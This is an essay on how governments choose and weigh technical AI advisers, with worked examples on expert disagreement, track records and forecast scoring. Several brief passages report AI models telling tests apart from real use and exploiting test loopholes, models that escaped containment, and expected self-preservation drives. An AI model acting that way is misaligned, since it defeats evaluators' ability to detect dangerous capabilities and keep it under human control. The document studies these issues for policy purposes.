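# How governments choose, hear and understand technical experts on AI

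## Why governments need AI experts and what can go wrong

Expert advice on artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the knowledge and judgement that technical specialists give to the people who make rules for AI. Those people are mostly politicians, lawyers and career officials, and few of them have ever trained an AI model. The systems they worry about most are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time (frontier AI), which come from a small number of companies. So they rely on experts, and often have to practise what philosophers call deference, which means accepting a claim because an expert makes it, without judging the grounds for it themselves.

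In *Position*, a paper on technical talent in government, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) describe three tasks for which officials need technical experts: working out which risks deserve attention, turning a broad aim into a rule that someone can apply, and checking whether companies obey it. The European Union's AI Act illustrates the second task. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Judging whether this threshold picks out the dangerous models, or how a company might get around it, takes someone who understands training. Enforcing the threshold takes the same expertise; Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that no method existed for verifying that a developer was training a large model at all.

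### Who decides and who advises

Here, a decision-maker is anyone with formal power to act on advice, such as a minister, legislator, regulator or diplomat. In the United States, President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at the head of a White House task force on AI in October 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Neither post is technical. Britain gained its first AI minister with a seat at cabinet meetings in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, holds much of the power over frontier models.

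Governments get expert advice in several forms. A standing panel is a group of outside experts who repeatedly assess evidence but make no decisions. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada named a 13-member panel of this kind in October 2026; the United Nations and the EU each have a larger one. A government with a single question may prefer a one-off report, such as the one on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his council of science advisers (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Or it may want one trusted adviser close to the centre of government. In September, for example, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung as security adviser to the British prime minister's AI Taskforce.

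Some states also employ their own specialists. The best-known in-house unit is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Some of the institute's staff are on secondment, meaning another employer lends them to the state temporarily. Legislatures hold hearings, where members question witnesses, usually in public. The House of Commons Liaison Committee holds such sessions with the prime minister, and Burnham wrote to it about AI on 30 November (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026).

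These bodies overlap in membership. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, sits on Canada's council and the EU's panel, co-chairs the UN's panel, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts. The overlap is not improper, since each body has many other members, but a minister who finds all four in agreement has heard fewer than four independent opinions.

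### Choosing, hearing and understanding

For advice to be useful, a government has to choose people whose judgement deserves trust. It then has to hear them, which means getting their advice to someone with the power to act while the decision is still open. Inviting them to a meeting is not enough. Finally, the person who receives the advice has to understand what the adviser meant, including how sure the adviser was.

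Governments can fail at choosing, hearing or understanding experts, even when they do the other two well. A minister might see an adviser every week, understand everything the adviser says and still make bad policy because the adviser was wrong. Ministers cannot easily guard against this, since they usually lack the knowledge to tell which of two disagreeing experts to believe (the two-expert problem). A bad choice of adviser also does more harm when the other steps go well, because a poor adviser does little damage if nobody listens.

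A government fails to hear its experts when no path leads from them to the decision, even if they are good and could explain themselves well. One such path doesn't guarantee others. The UK's AI Security Institute has "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job notice. Yet in October 2026 the prime minister was still looking for an AI adviser to fill a gap in his own policy unit, the team that would advise him day to day on frontier AI and jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), citing The Guardian.

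Understanding is the easiest step to overlook, because officials and experts can all leave a meeting satisfied even when the officials have misunderstood the advice. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One official may take this to mean that the models are dangerous, while another may take it to mean that nobody has shown any danger. The tests left open whether the models would provide such help, and that uncertainty calls for a different response than either reading suggests.

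Reuel and colleagues recount how engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software at issue in the Boeing 737 crashes. The agency classed the software as low-risk and therefore did not examine it more closely. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. But the agency had engineers on staff and legal authority over the aircraft, and neither made up for its limited understanding of how the software could fail.

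### An invented example

Some arithmetic helps here. Every number in it is invented. Suppose a government picks a credible adviser 80% of the time, the adviser's message reaches the decision-maker 70% of the time, and the decision-maker takes it as meant 60% of the time. If the steps have no bearing on one another, the chances multiply:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

The government uses good advice in about 34% of its decisions, although no single step works less than 60% of the time.

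Suppose the government can improve only one step. Raising understanding, the weakest, from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the result to 45%. Raising choosing, the strongest, from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it only to 38%, and even a perfect score in choosing would give just 42%. Part of the difference is that 0.2 is a bigger rise than 0.1. With equal rises of 0.1, improving the weakest step is still better, but only slightly, at 39% against 38%. This is because a rise in one step increases the result by the size of the rise times the product of the other two steps, and that product is largest for the weakest step. In this example, then, the usual advice to fix the weakest step holds mainly because that step has the most room to improve.

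The 34% also leaves out bad advice. The government picks the wrong adviser in 20 of every 100 decisions, and if it acts on bad advice as often as on good advice, it does so in about 8 of those 20.

| Per 100 decisions | Good advice used | Bad advice used |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 8 |
| Understanding raised to 0.8 | 45 | 11 |
| Choosing raised to 0.9 | 38 | 4 |

Understanding experts better leads to 7 more decisions based on good advice than choosing them better does, but also to 7 more based on bad advice. Which improvement to prioritise therefore depends on the stakes. If following a bad adviser does more harm than following a good one does good, the government should focus on choosing experts better, even though the headline percentage favours understanding them better.

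The reasoning so far assumes that the three steps are independent, but in practice they aren't. This matters because, with the same success rates, a government could use good advice in anywhere from 10% to 60% of its decisions. Out of 100 decisions, choosing fails in 20, hearing in 30 and understanding in 40. If those failures never fall on the same decision, at least one step fails in 90 decisions, and the government uses good advice in the other 10. If they overlap as much as possible, they affect only 40 decisions.

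Some factors help or harm several steps at once. Officials with technical training are better at both spotting weak candidates and understanding strong ones, so a ministry without such staff will tend to fail at both. Other factors help one step but harm another. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026, two former officials said that staff at the US government's centre for testing AI models now report informally to a White House office. Some observers think the move could win the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings. Both could be right, since the arrangement may make the president's staff more likely to hear from the centre but make what they hear less useful.

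### What makes AI hard to get advice on

Many fields strain this system of advice. A car regulator can at least buy a car and crash it into a wall, as the US highway safety agency does before publishing the results. With frontier AI, much of what an adviser would need to know is held inside the companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 between them. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. The list, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, is hand-picked rather than complete, but changing a few disputed entries would not close a gap of 87 to one.

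Companies have also become less forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, close to its 2023 level. The score depends a good deal on how much effort a company puts into reporting, so some of the fall may reflect lost interest more than new secrecy. Either way, outside experts have less information to use when advising governments.

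Governments can ask AI companies for access to models and for information about them. An American executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before its release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The EU has gone further and sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about models that escaped containment, with questions that its expert panel helped to write (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). But access is less informative than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The people with the most direct knowledge of a frontier model also tend to work for the company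 that built it, so a government choosing experts will often have to give up some inside knowledge or some independence.

A government could try to hire experts away from AI companies, but it would struggle to match their pay. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Most offers at the UK AI Security Institute, which pays well for a public body, fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The top of that range is less than a fifth of OpenAI's average stock-based pay, and OpenAI pays salaries as well. The typical OpenAI engineer may get much less than the average, though, because a few very large grants can raise it. The EU's AI Office is probably understaffed and does not offer competitive pay, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and it must also follow the Commission's rigid hiring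 rules. The shortage goes back years. Reuel and colleagues cite US figures, published in 2017, showing that less than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government.

Regulators sometimes deal with this by relying on outside auditors and standards bodies. Reuel and colleagues doubt that this solves much. They found few organisations able to do the audits, and standards bodies draw heavily on the industry whose obligations they help to write. That creates a risk of capture, where a public body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

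Expert advice on AI can also go out of date quickly. The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the members the following February, and the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ten months is quick for the UN, but a good part of the subject can change in about that time. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. An expert's advice that only a few firms have some hacking ability may therefore be correct when given but out of date before the rule takes effect. Written advice has the same problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes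 a year before. Newer models have since gone well past that.

Waiting for firmer evidence is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a similar view from the UN panel, which warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Neither group offers a way out, and I doubt that better advice alone could provide one, since how much risk to accept while waiting is partly a political question.

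Leading researchers also disagree about the largest risks, and surveys of the field show the same range of views. This is partly because they disagree about where the technology is heading. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and they state that their text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. In a settled field, almost any competent specialist would give a minister roughly the same advice, but two equally qualified AI experts may give opposite answers to the most serious questions, so the choice of adviser partly determines the policy.

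## Who counts as an expert on AI

A government that wants good advice needs some idea of what makes a person an expert. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a definition that others in the field still dispute. He defines an expert as someone who holds more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial amount in absolute terms, since being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public isn't enough. Finally, the expert must be able to work out correct answers to new questions. A person whom many people wrongly believe to meet this standard has only a reputation for expertise.

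The definition is hard to apply. *What do experts know* objects that a student who has taken one chemistry course is not yet a chemistry expert, despite knowing more chemistry than most people. Likewise, a keen chatbot user may know more about AI than the average minister without being an expert. Requiring more knowledge helps, but it is not obvious how much to require. According to *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, other philosophers define an expert as someone who can help laypeople understand things. That fits an adviser's job well, but on this view help counts only if it succeeds, so the adviser still has to be right.

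Goldman also separates the main questions in a field from questions about the evidence, such as which studies exist and what leading researchers make of them. Someone who knows the evidence thoroughly but is wrong about the main questions is an expert only in a weak sense. Nobody can yet check who is right about some of the main questions in AI, such as whether very advanced systems will escape human control. A government therefore cannot establish that anyone is an expert on that question in the strong sense, but it can find out whether a candidate knows the evidence.

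Fame, seniority, credentials and confidence are at best indirect signs of expertise. Fame shows what other people believe about a scientist. A credential shows that established experts once judged its holder competent, and many senior AI researchers earned theirs before today's systems existed. Seniority shows how long someone has worked in a field, but experience improves judgement only under certain conditions. Confidence may be the worst guide. Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people's confidence often depends much more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so someone with thin, repetitive evidence can feel very sure and will tend to sound sure.

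### The two-expert problem

Suppose a minister asks two computer scientists how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the end of humanity or something comparably final. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites these as the two extremes. The minister has no reliable opinion on the subject and no time to become an expert before deciding. This is the two-expert problem, which Goldman compares to that of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can still ask whether each witness was there and had good eyesight.

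Goldman identifies five similar checks on experts: the arguments the two experts give, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials).

Novices can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, but Goldman thinks watching the experts debate may still help. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, even if the listener can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence because they may come from coaching. In debates about AI risk, the two sides often don't rebut each other's points. Field describes how some researchers reason from existing systems while others reason from the extreme case of very advanced ones, so each side can regard the other's best points as irrelevant.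 A minister may therefore hear few rebuttals, even if both sides reply often.

Agreement from other experts looks like the obvious tie-breaker, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Here is an example with invented numbers. A minister thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. An expert then endorses it, and this expert would do so 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those chances is 2, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the minister's probability rises to 67%. Then a second expert agrees. The minister should now multiply the odds by:

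P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

If the second expert is just as reliable and reached the view separately, this ratio is also 2, and the probability rises to 80%. But if the second expert would agree with the first 90% of the time whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67%, however many such experts are added. An expert who would agree with the first only 40% of the time would also add nothing if that rate were the same whether or not the claim was true.

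In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady accepts that siding with whichever view has more experts behind it is often a bad idea, and this is the point that matters to a minister.

In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" when proposing steps towards global governance of AI. He was arguably relying on the number of experts who agreed. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that his remarks presented a deeply divided field as if it had one view. A list of signatures includes only people who agree, and it does not show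 how many of them reached their view separately. Fisher and Severini mention that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, trained many of the scientists at the centre of the AI boom of the 2010s. Those scientists may share some of his assumptions, even though they can think for themselves.

Credentials don't settle the matter either. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, but LeCun dismisses the risk that AI could cause human extinction, which the other two take very seriously.

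An outsider can discover experts' interests more easily, but people disagree about which way those interests bias experts. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that developers play down the dangers because their careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, suspects that some company heads exaggerate the dangers so that regulation will shut out competitors. An official who learns that an expert owns shares in an AI company has reason to suspect bias, but may not know in which direction.

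Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a novice can check them after the event. In 2000 only someone with special knowledge could predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Some forecasts about AI can be checked within months, but a forecast of catastrophe can't be checked in time to help anyone choose an adviser.

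Goldman's conclusion is mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem. Governments can't do that because they have to appoint somebody.

### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with specialists, and some have it without being able to do the work themselves. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes it as the medium of communication in peer review and review committees, which makes it relevant to advisory panels.

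Collins tested himself after spending years among physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space-time), although he could not do their calculations or help build their equipment. In an early test, he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to work out who was who. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a more elaborate version with eight new questions. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who wrote it, for a maximum total of 32.

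| Who answered | Score from specialists | Score from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists scored Collins close to their own colleagues and well above other physicists from the same department. The social scientists, who had no background in the subject, gave everyone about the same score. A minister listening to AI experts is in much the same position as these social scientists. Two physicists from another university were only slightly better markers. One scored the specialists clearly higher than anyone else, but the other marked almost at random, so general scientific training may not help an official much.

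The test was tiny, and the markers read separate answers, whereas Goldman's novice watches two experts challenge each other. The scores are still evidence against a critic's claim in Physics World that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could only talk about them. The evidence isn't decisive, because a referee may have to check calculations and these questions didn't require any.

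Interactional expertise fades without regular contact. Collins had seen less of the physicists since the mid-2000s and missed a change in their field. On one question he gave an answer that had been right a decade earlier, and he was sure the physicists had all got it wrong. AI changes faster than their field did, so an official or former engineer who last followed it closely three years ago could easily be more out of date than Collins was.

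Collins most missed knowing whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked to outsiders like a potential Nobel-winning discovery. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had sunk so low. An official could not learn that from the paper. Relying on this kind of inside knowledge is risky, since a community that ignores a discredited colleague will also ignore him when he is right. But a government without any access to it will waste time on work that specialists dismissed long ago. Such access is hard to arrange because few jobs let people become fluent in a field without contributing to it, as Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* points out.

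### When experience makes judgement reliable

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying expert intuition, Kahneman its failures and Klein its successes, but they largely agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough that observable signs reliably accompany particular outcomes, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some neonatal nurses can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses have seen many such infants. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not meet these conditions, however experienced they are.

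These conditions apply to intuition, which is judgement that comes to mind without deliberate analysis. Much advice to ministers is intuitive, because the expert gives it on the spot in reply to a question.

Kahneman and Klein did not study AI, but their conditions are fairly easy to apply to it. An engineer who trains models finds out within hours or days whether a change improved the results. Someone who tries to trick a model into breaking its rules finds out at once whether it worked. Both can develop real skill, although the next generation of models may make part of it obsolete.

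It is much harder to predict from test results how a model will behave in public use. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a tester might collect years of reassuring feedback and learn the wrong lesson from it. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings where feedback misleads people in this way. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The physician was spreading the disease by touching each patient's tongue without washing in between.

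Forecasts of the economy ten years from now, or of whether very advanced AI would escape control, meet both conditions poorly, and feedback on them comes once, late or never. Experts can still reason carefully about such questions, and a minister can ask to see the reasoning, but the experts' gut feelings about the answer deserve little extra weight.

Skill at one task is also weak evidence of skill at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are reliable on unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing fraud, and neither they nor observers can easily tell the limits of their skill.

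### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Field's survey suggests that expertise in AI is fractionated too. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters are loose. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both.

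Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. "Instrumental convergence", a basic concept in AI safety, is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% of respondents had at most heard of it. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Some of this may be unfamiliarity with jargon, because 43% knew equally little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory.

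The paper's abstract misstates one of these results. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. If 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it is probably higher still, because the 63% includes people who recognised the term but knew nothing more.

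Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People could also be reading safety research because they are already worried. Field had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, and it barely changed their minds. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the text might have had a bigger effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

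The survey's sample is also small and may be skewed. The response rate was about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Respondents needed only a year of relevant work to qualify as experts. The published percentages suggest that just eight of the 86 people who gave their occupation were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. The survey is decent evidence that capable machine-learning researchers may know little about safety research, but it is poor evidence of how common either worldview is.

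### Which fields count

Yampolskiy had already argued that governments and the public listen to the wrong experts. On this view, skill at building AI does not bring expertise in its safety, just as someone who knows everything about cement is not necessarily an expert on where a building's emergency exits should go. Yampolskiy would also discount the views of business executives, web developers and psychologists who comment on the subject. This would leave governments with a fairly small pool of safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were already worried about AI.

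Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 brief from the research institute Data & Society, would widen the pool of experts. They describe AI systems as sociotechnical, meaning that what a system does depends on its design and on the people and institutions around it. Their most persuasive example concerns two crashes involving self-driving vehicles. American investigators concluded that the vehicles had appropriate safety features, and that the crashes happened because the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly, which an engineer who examined only the vehicles would have missed.

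Oduro and Kneese want the US government to hire social scientists and humanities scholars without also requiring technical skills. They also want it to make companies that sell it AI evaluate the social side of their systems. Similar reasoning supports consulting people who know a particular sector, such as nurses or benefits officers, because they know how their colleagues will really use a new system. The crashes show that a purely technical assessment can miss the cause of a failure, though it is unclear whether a sociologist would have foreseen it. Oduro and Kneese say they don't mean to devalue technical work.

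Fisher and Severini want a wider idea of expertise for a different reason. They think disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on beliefs about history and technological change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that progress in any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that overall progress keeps accelerating as new technologies replace old ones. Knowing how to train a model helps little in assessing that claim, and a historian of technology may be better placed to question it. (Fisher and Severini agree that other disputes, such as whether current methods can keep scaling up, are highly technical.) But a historian gets no quicker feedback about the distant future than an engineer does, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to prefer the historian's hunches.

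Each of these arguments raises the standing of its authors' own field. Yampolskiy researches AI safety, Data & Society does sociotechnical research, and Fisher and Severini belong to a university department of government. The arguments could all still be right, because they mostly concern different questions. Once a government has decided what it wants to know, it is often fairly clear which field to ask. It is harder to agree on which questions deserve a government's attention, and no specialist can settle that by expertise alone.

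### Two candidates

A minister might ask a prize-winning AI scientist how many jobs AI will eliminate over the next ten years. The answer depends partly on what AI will be able to do, where the scientist has contributory expertise, and partly on how employers, workers and customers respond, which is a matter for labour economics. On the second part, the scientist may resemble the neighbouring physicists in Collins's test. Specialists scored that group closer to the social scientists than to themselves, even though one of the physicists had picked up a fair amount from seminars and papers. The minister probably won't notice when the scientist moves from one subject to the other, and the prize makes it less likely that anyone in the room will ask about it.

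The minister could ask which studies of AI and employment the scientist finds convincing, and what their critics say. A scientist who couldn't answer would not be an expert on jobs even in Goldman's weak sense. A labour economist would know those studies better, but doesn't get prompt feedback on ten-year forecasts either. The minister would do better to ask the scientist which tasks AI is likely to take over, pass the answer to economists, and be suspicious of any single number they give.

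If a regulator wants to know why a company's model sometimes ignores its instructions, the person who knows most might be an engineer who has no doctorate or publications but has spent a year testing that model. The engineer has contributory expertise and, over thousands of trials, has seen the result of each one almost immediately. On this narrow question, the engineer's judgement is probably better than the prize-winner's. This advantage may not extend to predicting how the public will use the model or deciding whether the company should release it.

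The regulator still has to find out whether the engineer is competent. The engineer's colleagues are best placed to judge, but they share an employer and may have formed their opinions together. The regulator could instead ask the engineer to predict in writing how the model will behave in a set of new tests, and then run the tests. Anyone could compare the predictions with the results, even without inside knowledge. For this to work, the regulator needs access to the model and staff who can design tests that the engineer has not seen.

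## Choosing experts by their track record

An engineer's written predictions help a regulator choose between experts only if the regulator has a fair way to score them. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability, the scorer records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared gap over N forecasts:

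Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Perfect foresight gets 0, and answering 50% every time gets 0.25.

In an invented example, several advisers forecast whether each of five AI companies will release a new model this year, and four of the five do. An adviser who said 80% for every company scores 0.16, one who said 100% scores 0.20 and one who said 50% scores 0.25. The first does best of the three because 80% of the companies released a model. This match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is called calibration. But that adviser could not tell which companies were more likely to release a model. Another adviser who gave 95% to the four that did and 10% to the one that didn't would score 0.004.

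The Brier score rewards honesty, since someone who believes the chance is 80% does best on average by saying so. It also depends on how hard the questions were, so two advisers' scores are comparable only if they answered the same ones. Colson and Cooke (2017) object more generally, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, to scoring each question separately and adding up the results. An expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100 heads, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong.

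### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method, the classical model, scores an expert's answers as a set. It deals with quantities, such as a price or a death toll. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its central idea as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The British government, the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security have commissioned studies that use it.

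The analyst starts by writing seed questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers (or soon will) but the experts don't. The experts answer them alongside the study's main questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the main questions were about future ones.

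For each question, the expert gives three figures, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert asked what percentage a new AI model scored on a test might say 20, 50 and 80. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true score is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50 and a 5% chance that it is above 80. The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, the true answers should fall in a well-calibrated expert's four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

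The analyst then counts where the true answers fell and calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in each interval and p is the share that belongs there. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Comparing T with a standard statistical curve (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the calibration score, so a higher score is better.

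Suppose two invented experts each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | T | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For A the sum is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 0.89. Two of A's ten answers and seven of B's fell outside the 90% range, where one would be expected for each expert. If each answer had a 10% chance of falling outside the range, and the questions were unrelated, seven or more misses would happen about once in 110,000 tries.

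Calibration alone would reward experts who gave uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst takes the range spanned by all the experts' figures and the true answer, extends it by 10% at each end, and calculates the fraction r of it that each of an expert's intervals covers. The information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. Suppose the extended range on the test-score question runs from 0 to 100. Expert A's figures of 20, 50 and 80 give an information score of 0.23. If B answered 40, 50 and 60, the score would be 1.15, about five times as high.

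The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, with each expert's weight proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If those information scores were typical of all ten questions, A's product would be 0.83 × 0.23, or about 0.19, and B's would be about 0.0001. B's narrow ranges would barely help, and A would get more than 99.9% of the weight. The analyst usually also sets a minimum calibration score, below which an expert's weight is zero, and picks the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score.

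### Whether the weights improve the forecast

Real experts often differ even more than A and B do. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that on a typical panel, the best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst's. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, they report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate. Professional analysts had picked these experts for their knowledge, so knowing a subject doesn't guarantee knowing how uncertain to be about it.

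Weighting experts by their scores doesn't necessarily give better forecasts than a plain average. Early tests favoured weighting, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that one comparison judged the weights with the same formula and seed questions that had produced them. This would tend to make the weights look better than they were.

Colson and Cooke dealt with the second problem by splitting each study's seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, tested them on the rest and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. But Colson and Cooke still measured success by multiplying calibration by information. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts were somewhat worse calibrated than the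 plain average and scored higher because they were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, but a government that mainly fears false confidence might still prefer the plain average.

Other researchers got weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found weighting experts by their track record did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could be due to chance. They also report that Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the work to 40. All of these researchers removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the forecast on the removed question.

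Cooke argues that this procedure is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the tester judges it on the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse. The example shows the direction of the bias but probably exaggerates its usual size, because the two experts disagree so evenly and so sharply. Cooke has an obvious interest in the model's success, but the data from the older studies are public, and critics have used them.

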